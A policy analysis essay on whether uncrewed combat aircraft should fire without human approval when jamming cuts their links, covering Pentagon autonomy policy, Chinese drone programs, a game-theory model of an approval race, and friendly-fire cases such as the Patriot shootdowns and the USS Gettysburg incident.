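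If the CCA has tracked the flight throughout, an approval from ten minutes ago still applies to the same aircraft. Stealthy aircraft and radar jammers are designed to break tracks, and even a short break can make the approval unreliable. After about four seconds without tracking, two fighters 2 km apart could each have covered half the distance between them, so the CCA could no longer tell which was which. The mix-up is harmless if the pilot approved both, but if one of them joined the formation later, the CCA may shoot an aircraft that nobody chose.

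In the *Just Security* analysis, Noah Tan raises the same difficulty in ground combat. In his example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. Tan asks whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and suggests that this would arguably break the chain of human judgment. If the drones then broke the law of war, he adds, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the first attack would be responsible.

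Tan's tanks are slower than fighters. At 10 metres per second, a tank could be up to 12 km away after 20 minutes, somewhere in an area of about 450 km². A fighter covers 12 km in 48 seconds. If an approval for a tank formation becomes doubtful after 20 minutes, an approval for a flight of fighters would become equally doubtful in less than a minute, unless the CCA is tracking them.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to *Just Security*, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, recognize and rank targets with its camera, and detonate without a command. The operation is good evidence that people can choose targets and leave the end of the attack to software. But most of the targets were parked aircraft, which would still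 be in the same place a minute after the signal dropped. In air combat, the targets would be moving, so the operators' approval would have become outdated far more quickly.

An approval also depends on facts that the CCA's sensors can't detect, even if they track the target perfectly. A pilot may have chosen a flight as a target because it was heading for an American tanker, and five minutes later the flight may have turned for home. The commander may have moved a boundary, or the two governments may have agreed to a ceasefire.

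An order to attack a class of target doesn't go out of date in the same way, because an enemy model of fighter is still that model an hour later. But whoever gave the order had to foresee everything else that might fly through the area. A CCA that loses track of its targets during an outage of a few minutes must therefore either stop attacking or fall back on a class order, which in the Pentagon's terms would turn it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The 2012 Department of Defense directive explicitly ruled out that change for uncrewed aircraft, while the 2023 version leaves it to senior review. *Just Security* interprets current policy as not authorizing any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never directly said that it has none in use.

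### Whether deciding beforehand is enough

The Pentagon holds that people can exercise enough judgment beforehand, as long as their orders have limits. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the revised version added a limit on area to the existing one on time. He concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". The revised directive also defines a specific target group in a way that rules out whole classes of aircraft. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the text because it settles how much a semi-autonomous weapon may do alone.

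Scharre also noticed that the 2023 version drops a condition from the 2012 text, which exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior review only where people were alongside them. Those people could, for example, shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The change matters a good deal when a link fails, because jamming can stop a pilot who has only a radio from shutting a weapon down, but not someone beside it.

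Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that the directive set requirements for developing weapons but did not prohibit any particular one. On that view, a CCA that fights out of contact is acceptable if its makers meet those requirements. A Pentagon official went further in 2026, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Since the directive permits weapons that select their own targets, the statement can only be true if whoever launches the weapon counts as in the loop. The official placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software.

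There is a reasonable case that orders written before a mission preserve human judgment after the link is lost. A pilot who approves a shot in ten seconds, from a summary on a screen, may exercise less judgment than a planning staff that spent an afternoon on the order with lawyers, intelligence reports and a map of civilian air routes. Commanders have also always given people general orders and sent them out of contact. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* expects airmen to exercise "mission command", in which a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it, through networks of uncrewed aircraft. But a captain who is cut off from headquarters can still notice that the situation has changed and decide that the general would not want the attack. In a CCA that has lost its link, software has to handle whatever the planners failed to anticipate.

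The law of war is one reason to want control closer to the strike. It requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and a commander who has lost contact with a CCA can neither learn this nor act on it. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for years for a treaty guaranteeing meaningful human control over the use of force. In its review of the new directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it kept many of the old policy's shortcomings, including the waiver of senior review for urgent military need. The group also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review.

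No weapon had been reviewed, which may have been because nobody had proposed one autonomous enough to need it, or because officials had been generous in classifying weapons as semi-autonomous or exempt. Either way, seven years after the policy began, there was no record to show whether the review makes advance judgment trustworthy, as it is supposed to.

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a more specific position in 2021, urging states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and those designed to attack people. It would restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, to situations without civilians, and to a limited area, period and scale, with people able to supervise them and step in. A CCA hunting fighters for half an hour over a closed stretch of sea could meet nearly all of these conditions, which most autonomous weapons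 used on land could not do. It would stop meeting the supervision condition when its link failed. The Red Cross does not call for approval of each shot, so its disagreement with the Pentagon is over whether a weapon may keep selecting targets when nobody can stop it.

Advance approval can also become a formality, even if every commander follows the rules. With one aircraft per 10,000 km², an order covering a block of sky 30 km square for ten minutes would bring the CCA into contact with about half an aircraft on average, if each takes about two minutes to cross. The commander can look at the current picture and have a fair idea of what the order will lead to. If the block is 300 km square and the order lasts six hours, about nine aircraft are inside at any moment, each takes about 20 minutes to cross, and roughly 170 pass through in all. The commander still signs only one order, but it covers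 scores of aircraft that hadn't taken off when the commander signed it.

If a staff reissues the large order every morning, changing only the date, it is hard to see what human judgment adds beyond a decision to be at war in that part of the sky. Broad orders cause this problem, not jamming, since commanders could write them just as broadly with a perfect link. In 2026 the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego publicized his warning against any revision of the directive that curtails the ability of "commanders and operators" to exercise human judgment. The standard he defended still leaves room for such orders, because including commanders allows judgment to come early and the wording sets no limit on how much a single judgment may cover.

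### When software writes the list

A person may sign an order that software has largely written. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the important decision is moving out of the drone or missile and into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and times the strikes. They think Pentagon policy still focuses mainly on the weapon. They would apply the term "autonomous weapon system" to any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs a whole force.

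For a CCA, planning software might propose the class of target, the block of sky and the hours, and a commander might accept the proposal in less than a minute. The CCA would then follow its orders exactly. Formally, a person would have decided everything, but most of the judgment would have been lost before take-off, while every link was working. Anyone who relies on advance approval has to answer this objection, and a rule about what the CCA does when its link fails would not answer it.

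Bondar and Mande base their case on staffing as well as jamming. They estimate that a single attack by one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage, and they see software as the only way to manage such drones in large numbers. They call the link to the operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course without it. That description fits a drone that someone steers by video, but a CCA flies itself, so it can keep flying when it stops receiving orders from outside.

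Jamming also works against the software they describe. A program that directs hundreds of aircraft needs links to all of them, and jamming that cuts off the pilot will often cut off the program too. A jammed CCA then has only its own sensors and whatever it last received. Bondar and Mande write that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a single drone, though later in the same paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Whether or not such systems exist, a jammed aircraft has less information for choosing targets than a pilot or a well-connected program would.

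### How far jamming carries the argument

Jamming supports the narrow conclusion, that militaries will give up approving each shot, only if outages last long enough. Even if the link works for only one second in every twenty, the CCA's last approval is never more than about 20 seconds old, and an untracked fighter can't have gone more than 5 km in that time. The pilot can therefore keep approving particular targets in short messages. If the link is down for ten minutes at a time, approvals of particular aircraft expire unless the CCA can track them, and a military that insists on such approvals has to accept a CCA that mostly holds fire. Tests against realistic jamming are needed to show how often outages would last that long, and the frequency will probably differ between a CCA 20 km from its pilot and one 200 km away.

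Jamming is evidence against the middle conclusion, that people will only supervise. A commander who expects outages can't rely on the pilot's ability to stop the CCA, because the pilot will lose it when it is needed most. Engineers would have to make the aircraft safe enough without that ability, which is a reason to give the aircraft narrower orders during an outage than before it. Some advocates of autonomy would instead give the aircraft more freedom during an outage, when it has the least information.

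A broken link does not imply that human judgment will leave the decision to use force. Each of the five instructions is a human decision, including the order to fire on a class of target. But commanders can reduce the role of judgment by letting an order last longer. Suppose a CCA's permission to fire on particular aircraft lapses unless the pilot renews it every two minutes. In that time, an approved target that the CCA has lost track of could move at most 30 km, so it would be somewhere within about 2,800 km² of sky. But two minutes of jamming would stop the CCA from firing, and an enemy would soon discover this. With a ten-minute limit, the enemy would have to jam for five times as long, but the area would be 25 times as large. A commander who is losing aircraft will want the longer limit, and how long a limit governments allow will depend partly on what they expect the other side's aircraft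 to do.

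## Will adversaries let machines decide without human approval?

There is no good public evidence that China has decided to let its uncrewed jets fire without a person's approval. It unveiled several new types in 2025 and 2026 and has said little about how they fire, but in what it has said, people give permission. Russia has probably gone further, but with a small munition that attacks ground targets. The premise that an adversary will delegate the decision first is therefore mostly a forecast. It may still come true, because a software change could let the same aircraft fire without approval.

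### The aircraft China has shown

China paraded new uncrewed aircraft through Beijing on 3 September 2025, and outside reports disagreed on how many there were. The South China Morning Post (2025) counted at least four unnamed aircraft and reported that military observers could only speculate about them. Chen, in *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade*, counted two uncrewed combat aircraft and two CCAs. The War Zone's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025) counted at least five designs that resembled American CCAs, but suggested that one looked more like a high-performance uncrewed fighter. Janes (2025) counted seven new uncrewed types of all kinds. A parade shows an aircraft's shape and size but not its software, and an aircraft carried on a truck may never have flown.

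The GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing jet, is the furthest along. The Chinese air force announced in November 2025 that it had entered service, according to *Chiny stworzyły drona stealth do niszczenia obrony przeciwlotniczej Tajwanu i Indii* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The air force also released film of it flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, a jet that specializes in jamming. Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* quoted a Chinese commentator who described it as a weapon against ships and ground targets, and said it had scored a first-round hit in training. Its ship-based version, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan* in late October 2026.

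The FH-97A is closer to an American CCA because its makers intend it for air combat. Feihong, a state-owned company, showed a model at the Zhuhai airshow in 2022 and what looks like a real aircraft there in December 2026. UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026) mentions pictures of the drone taking off from a runway during flight tests. The aircraft has air force markings, but that may only mean the military is evaluating it.

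### Who decides when they fire

China keeps the GJ-11's level of autonomy secret, but state television has described one live-fire test. According to Rzeczpospolita, cloud hid the target at first, and two operators identified it on a later pass and released the weapon. The Arabic-language i24NEWS report *الصين تكشف تفاصيل جديدة عن طائرتها الشبحية GJ-11* adds that operators control the flight path and send instructions from a cabin that a transport aircraft can carry to the theatre. This is closer to remote control than anything F-22 pilots have done with the YFQ-44A.

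In China as in the United States, one peacetime test is weak evidence of wartime orders. China also has a motive to change this arrangement, because an enemy can jam a link to a distant ground cabin more easily than one to a nearby fighter. A force that relies on ground links therefore has more to gain from software that can fight without them.

Feihong's description of the FH-97A is ambiguous. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports in *FH-97A真機珠海航展首度曝光！ 改回背部進氣自主空戰閉環解密* (2026) that, according to Feihong, the aircraft completes the whole chain on its own after human authorization, from reconnaissance through the strike to damage assessment. HK01 takes this to mean that a pilot in a fighter behind the drone gives permission to fire and the drone then locks on and launches, so a person keeps the final decision. But Feihong's wording puts reconnaissance after the authorization. Read literally,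 it describes a person releasing the aircraft to find and attack a target, which would make it an autonomous weapon system under Pentagon policy. Feihong is promoting its product, and either reading would suit a buyer.

Chinese pilots are training to work with uncrewed aircraft under jamming. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) relays Chinese military media reports that young pilots in one brigade fight simulated battles alongside virtual "loyal wingmen", a common name for uncrewed jets that accompany fighters. The simulator sends waves of targets and adds electromagnetic interference. The article leaves out what the virtual wingmen do when the interference cuts them off from the pilot, so it doesn't show whether China would let them act without human approval.

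The J-20S, a two-seat version of the J-20, is a small hint that China expects controlling uncrewed aircraft to keep people busy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* says the second crew member could control uncrewed aircraft, and cites a former Chinese air force researcher who thought one pilot would have too much to do. American officials, by contrast, have said that tests show one F-22 pilot can comfortably direct up to six CCAs. On this narrow point, the American plan leaves more to software than the Chinese one.

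### Doctrine and central control

Chinese officers call warfare "intelligentized" when it uses artificial intelligence throughout sensing, planning and weapons. Chai Shan, a military author, wrote in the Chinese military's newspaper in September 2025 that air warfare would "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized, according to The Washington Times (2026). This is a prediction about technology, and it could come true even if a person still approved every target.

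Other Chinese writers argue that China's autonomous technology is not yet good enough to respond well to unfamiliar situations or attacks, according to CNA's *the race for sixth generation fighter supremacy* (2025). They propose pairing uncrewed aircraft with crewed fighters, so that people supply experience, intuition and the art of command. A report by John Chen and Emilie Stuart for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, summarized by Asia Times, found the Chinese concept rudimentary and unproven. Chinese analysts warned of confusion in large operations and vulnerable data links, and Chen and Stuart thought that centralized command and limited training also held autonomy back.

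A military's preference for central control could make it either less or more willing to let machines decide. A military that discourages captains from improvising has reason to distrust software that improvises. But software doesn't disobey, and a headquarters that writes the rules for thousands of aircraft may control them more closely than it controls its pilots. The Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026) describes a Feihong system called Hongshan that generates strike plans with AI and sends orders to machines about 2,600 km away. A Chinese expert it quotes said the distant machines must also be able to decide for themselves, to make up for satellite delays. A staff using such a system could keep central control while approving attacks in bulk, without looking at most of the targets.

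### What China has told the United Nations

In April 2018 China's delegation told UN talks in Geneva that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. A working paper it submitted that month applied the term only to weapons that were lethal, acted without human control throughout a task, could not be stopped, killed regardless of conditions and targets, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Almost no commander would want a weapon that met all five criteria, so a ban based on that definition would barely constrain China.

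China's 2022 paper added a category of acceptable autonomous weapons, which people keep under control and can suspend at any time. A jammed wingman that goes on choosing targets does not fit this category well, because nobody can suspend it. It does not fit the unacceptable category well either, because it does not kill indiscriminately or rewrite its own abilities. China's stated position therefore gives Washington no assurance about the case that matters most in the argument from jamming.

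American diplomacy gives Beijing no more assurance. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea were the only states to vote against it. China may have abstained rather than voted in favour.

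The following month, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the convention makes decisions by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members instead gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

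### What American officials assert

The claim that China will accept fewer limits is usually made without evidence. In 2024 The Cipher Brief quoted Philip Breedlove, a retired general who once commanded NATO's forces in Europe, as saying that America's opponents would be "eminently less concerned with collateral damage". He gave no example. In his best-known warnings about adversaries, Kendall also predicts how they will act without citing a Chinese order, test or exercise. The Cipher Brief article also quotes Martijn Rasser, a former CIA analyst, who said that "we don't really know how good the Chinese are", especially in military AI.

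Officials may have classified evidence that they can't cite. But evidence about capability would not settle the question, because a government can build software that fires alone and still forbid its use. Even if Breedlove is right that adversaries are indifferent to civilian deaths, they would still have other reasons for caution. A Chinese commander, for example, would not want software to shoot down Chinese fighters.

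### The V2U and the Kargu-2

The best-known weapons that may have chosen their own targets in war are small drones. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then crashes into its target). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security notes that it can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control.

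That account comes mainly from Ukraine, which has an interest in it but also has the wreckage. An onboard computer can show that a munition was able to choose a target, but it is harder to establish that the munition did so in a particular attack. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) similarly notes that, for autonomous weapons in general, public information often does not establish how far people were involved.

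The Kargu-2 case is weaker. A 2021 UN report on Libya's civil war described government forces using this Turkish drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that an operator carries out its precision strikes. The lack of a connection does not by itself prove that the drone chose its own targets, since Ukrainian drones also finish attacks without a link on targets that a pilot chose.

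Neither case is air-to-air combat, where both the incentives and the technology are different. If a V2U hits a burnt-out truck, Russia loses a cheap munition, but a CCA that makes the same kind of mistake might shoot down a friendly fighter or an airliner. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70s, a drone roughly the size of a fighter, over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its controllers had lost command of it. Russia did not leave the drone to software, though it may have had none fit to take over.

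### When a rival's choice forces yours

Kendall's argument depends only on the claim that each side will do better by giving up human approval, whatever the other does, so it doesn't require proof that China has done so. A simple table can be used to test this claim. In it, the United States and China each choose once whether to keep human approval, and the outcome in which both keep it counts as zero. G is what a side gains by being the only one that fires without waiting for approval. L is what a side loses by being the only one that waits. E is the harm a side suffers from its own machines' errors, such as the shooting down of friendly aircraft or the unintended spread of a war.

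| | China keeps approval | China gives it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States keeps approval | US: 0; China: 0 | US: −L; China: G − E |
| United States gives it up | US: G − E; China: −L | US: −E; China: −E |

If both sides give up human approval, neither gains a speed advantage, and each still suffers the harm from its machines' errors (E). If China keeps approval, the United States benefits from giving it up only if the advantage of being faster (G) is larger than E. If China gives it up, the United States should do the same only if the loss from being slower (L) is larger than E. Giving up approval is therefore the best choice whatever China does only if G and L are both larger than E.

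Suppose G and L are both 5 and E is 3. By giving up human approval, the United States gets 2 instead of 0 if China keeps approval, and −3 instead of −5 if China doesn't. China faces the same payoffs, so both sides give up approval and end at −3, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Kendall's argument assumes.

G, the gain from giving up approval alone, may well be smaller than L, the loss from being the only side to keep it. A country that expects to hold its own gains little from winning somewhat faster, while losing the air battle could mean losing the war. Any lead from going first would also shrink once the other side followed. If G is 2, L is 5 and E, the harm a side does itself by giving up approval, is 3, a side that gives up approval alone ends at −1, which is worse than the zero it gets if both keep it. Each side then prefers to give up approval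 only if the other has, so restraint can last only while each is confident that the other is keeping approval. If L is also smaller than E, neither side should give up approval even if its rival does, because doing so does a side more harm than good.

These values also change from one fight to the next, because the same delay does far more harm at 12 km than at 60 km. When a missile is seconds away, L is very large and mistaken identity is unlikely, so both sides will probably let machines fire. The table also omits the option of approving several specific aircraft at once, which keeps a human decision and lowers both G and L.

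### Whether either side could check

The United States has misjudged a rival's forces before. In the late 1950s, American officials warned of a "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought their estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. Such photographs can't show whether a Chinese uncrewed wingman waits for human approval, because the difference could be only in its software.

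Inspectors could in principle read the code, but it would reveal how the aircraft fights and how to deceive it, so neither air force would willingly hand it over. Even if one did, its engineers could load a different version the next day. Inspectors could check for this with a digital fingerprint, a short string computed from the software that changes if the software is altered. A matching fingerprint would confirm only that the aircraft was running the version they had read at the moment of the check, and only if they trusted the computer that reported it.

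The aircraft could also keep sealed, time-stamped records of who approved which target. After an accident or a peacetime clash, these could show whether a person had given approval. In a war they would come too late to reassure anyone, and they could not show whether the pilot had looked at the evidence or just pressed the button.

Behaviour is easier to observe than code. If Chinese wingmen flew home in exercise after exercise when jamming cut their links, American analysts would learn something about China's peacetime orders. The two governments could also agree to limits that are visible from outside, such as keeping armed uncrewed jets out of a strip of sky. This would leave the software unchecked but reduce the number of places where it mattered. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for legally binding prohibitions and controls.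 Without a way to check compliance, a treaty might restrain only the governments that already meant to comply.

### Forecasts that help cause the race

When neither side can check, each has to guess, and public statements affect the guess. If G is 2, L is 5 and E is 3, a side should keep approval as long as it thinks the chance that its rival has given it up is below one in three. The general formula is:

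p = (E − G) / (L − G)

Here p is the probability at which a side does equally well either way. Any statement that raises a government's estimate above p changes its best choice, even if the statement is false.

A planner in Beijing who reads the many such statements might fairly conclude that the Americans will delegate first. Kendall made his Reagan Forum remark while he was Air Force secretary. A Royal Australian Air Force teaching summary contrasts the Chinese approach with an American one that emphasizes advanced autonomy. CSIS's *Are Soldiers Obsolete?*, a conversation with Kendall about his book, has a subtitle that refers to "the Coming Conflict with China". American readers also encounter exaggeration. The Washington Times called Chai Shan's article an "internal" Chinese military report, although a newspaper had published it.

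Kendall's defenders can reply that if the United States keeps human approval and China doesn't, the United States might lose a war before it could correct the mistake. The formula partly supports them. If defeat makes L 50 instead of 5, p falls from a third to about 2 percent, and few governments could be that sure of a rival.

But that is a better reason to build the software than to use it. A force that had already tested its software could stop requiring human approval when it saw that the other side had done so. If it had misjudged its rival, it would suffer losses in the first days but perhaps not lose the war. However, its rival would see that it was ready to switch and would prepare to do the same.

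The reply also assumes that machine errors are much less harmful than defeat. If E is 30 instead of 3, p rises from 2 percent to 58 percent, and the same government should keep human approval until it thinks the other side has probably dropped it. The argument that governments will be forced to drop approval therefore depends heavily on how often the software would shoot at the wrong aircraft.

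## Would removing human approval cause more friendly fire?

Removing human approval would probably cause more friendly fire wherever a pilot has information about an aircraft that the software lacks. Where the pilot has only the software's data, approval mostly adds delay. Past accidents don't settle the question, because people made most of the wrong decisions, but partly because of bad information from their machines.

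### How pilots and software identify an aircraft

The most direct evidence that an aircraft is friendly is a coded radio reply. A fighter, ship or missile battery sends a coded question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. Militaries call this identification friend or foe (IFF), but it can only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder or old codes.

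Radar can also help identify an aircraft by its echo and flight path. The echo can suggest the type of aircraft, partly because spinning engine blades make it flicker, though this works poorly from some angles and doesn't help when both sides fly the same model. An aircraft that took off from an enemy airfield is probably hostile, and one in an agreed corridor is probably friendly and returning home. But a jet descending towards a ship could be attacking it or coming in to land on it.

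The last kind is shared track data. Friendly aircraft report their own positions and identities over a military radio network called Link 16, and everyone on the network can match those reports to the objects on their radar. If the network fails, a friendly aircraft still appears on the radar, but without its label.

Jamming that threatens the pilot's link to a CCA can also disrupt identification. Link 16 transmits between about 960 and 1,215 MHz, and IFF uses 1,030 and 1,090 MHz, so a jammer that covers the whole band interferes with both. If the pilot's orders travel over Link 16, the same jammer can disrupt them too.

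Jamming may block identification before it blocks the pilot's approval. Suppose the pilot is 20 km behind the CCA and an unknown aircraft is 60 km ahead of it. If both transmit with equal power and similar antennas, the unknown aircraft's reply reaches the CCA at one-ninth the strength of the pilot's message. Some level of jamming would therefore block the reply but not the approval, leaving the CCA with permission to fire and no good way of checking its target.

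The risk of friendly fire depends largely on what the software does with an aircraft it can't identify. Jamming makes it hold fire if its rules allow it to shoot only at confirmed enemies, but can make it shoot at its own side if they allow it to shoot at anything not confirmed as friendly. People choose between those rules before the flight, whether or not a pilot later approves each shot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

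During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that three aircrew died and that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. A third battery wrongly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot fired at it. The U.S. Army said nobody was hurt in that incident.

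Breaking Defense counts two allied aircraft among the targets of eleven Patriot launches, an error rate of 18 percent per launch. The rate was tiny relative to the tens of thousands of coalition flights. Both figures are correct, so a comparison of machines with people needs to specify whether it measures errors per launch or per flight.

The causes were partly mechanical. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the crew who shot it down had believed they were acting in self-defence and had followed the rules, according to Aviation Week. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that they had 60 seconds to decide whether the dot on the screen was a returning bomber or an incoming missile.

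According to SpaceNews, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot batteries had too much autonomy, that their identification systems performed poorly, and that the military couldn't combine their radar data with data from other sensors. It wanted operators to have a greater role in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as "puzzled" that a known deficiency had never been robustly fixed.

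Patriot operators were a poor safeguard against friendly fire. The general in charge of Army air defence complained of "unwarranted trust in automation" among Patriot crews, according to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, later studied the same problem and wrote in *Patriot Wars* that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Removing such a crew's approval would have changed little, because the crew was in no position to refuse.

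Better training might not have been enough, though. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military accidents, traces the Patriot malfunction to a gap between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. It argues that the Army could not have prevented the malfunction by improving its own culture and structure.

According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automatic firing would have made more sense if Iraq had launched heavy missile attacks. Instead, the coalition quickly controlled the air, so most of what the batteries' radars picked up was friendly. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders responded by barring crews from the fully automatic mode and telling pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The main fighting ended within weeks, so it is hard to know how much these changes helped.

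### Two ships whose crews decided

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew made the kind of mistake that also causes friendly fire. While fighting Iranian gunboats, they mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing.

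Kendall could fairly cite this case, because the software had the right data and frightened people misread them. A machine that fired only at descending aircraft would have let the airliner go, but one that fired at any aircraft that didn't answer radio warnings would have shot it down. The displays also made the mistake easier, because the large screens did not show altitude and operators had to read it off smaller ones. *Machine Failing* argues that choices about software development contributed to the accident too, without denying that people erred.

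The USS Gettysburg incident is the better comparison for a CCA because the ship's crew fired on friendly fighters in a battle with modern equipment. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Its crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

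Nearly every means of identification had failed that night or in the weeks before. Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening, and the ship had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The IFF system had been breaking down repeatedly, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

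The crew was also badly prepared. The ship had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Observers aboard thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group, and "forceful backup" (people willing to challenge the captain) on the cruiser. The Navy's investigators judged that the captain was wrong to shoot, given the information he had.

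A person had to approve each shot and got it wrong twice in about a minute, which counts against approval as a safeguard. Yet other people had the information that would have corrected him. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that the crew had labelled a missile. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Even then, the group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

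The sailors had not checked whether the IFF system was working. A program can check before every shot and hold fire on unidentified contacts if the system is down. But holding fire would also have left the ship open to a real cruise missile, and the Houthis had been firing those. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software, and officials told The War Zone that the IFF fault affected ships well beyond the Gettysburg. A fleet of CCAs running one program could share a fault in the same way.

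### Losses in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has produced one confirmed case of friendly fire and one disputed case. According to CENTCOM (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters just after 7 a.m. Kuwait time on 2 March, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

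The phrase "air defences" suggested a missile battery on the ground, and some early commentary on the loss of American F-15s in Kuwait drew lessons about automation. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully automated weapons. But the Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles after the F-15s appeared on local radar, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. If so, a human pilot hit three friendly aircraft with three missiles, in the closest recent parallel to what people fear from a CCA.

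The disputed case is an F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Iran's military claimed that another American F-16 had shot it down by accident, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 281*. Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that CENTCOM was investigating that possibility, and Raw Story's *US fighter jet crash takes humiliating turn* (2026) cited Air & Space Forces Magazine as finding it likely. But American officials had also told The Washington Post that they suspected an Iranian missile, according to The Daily Jagran's *Iran's Layered Defences Are Challenging US Air Power* (2026). Until investigators settle the cause, the crash isn't evidence for or against human approval.

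### What an error rate means

Suppose a force of CCAs detects 1,000 aircraft during a campaign, 200 friendly and 800 enemy. If the software fires at every enemy and mistakes 2 percent of the friendly aircraft for enemies, it will shoot at four friendly aircraft. If jamming blocks enough IFF replies and track data to raise that error rate to 10 percent, it will shoot at 20.

The ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft matters as much as the error rate. The last two rows of the table are for 990 friendly aircraft and ten enemies, a mix similar to the one over Iraq in 2003.

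| Friendly aircraft | Enemies | Error rate on friendly aircraft | Friendly aircraft shot at | Share of all targets that are friendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 800 | 2% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 800 | 10% | 20 | 2.4% |
| 990 | 10 | 2% | 20 | 66% |
| 990 | 10 | 10% | 99 | 91% |

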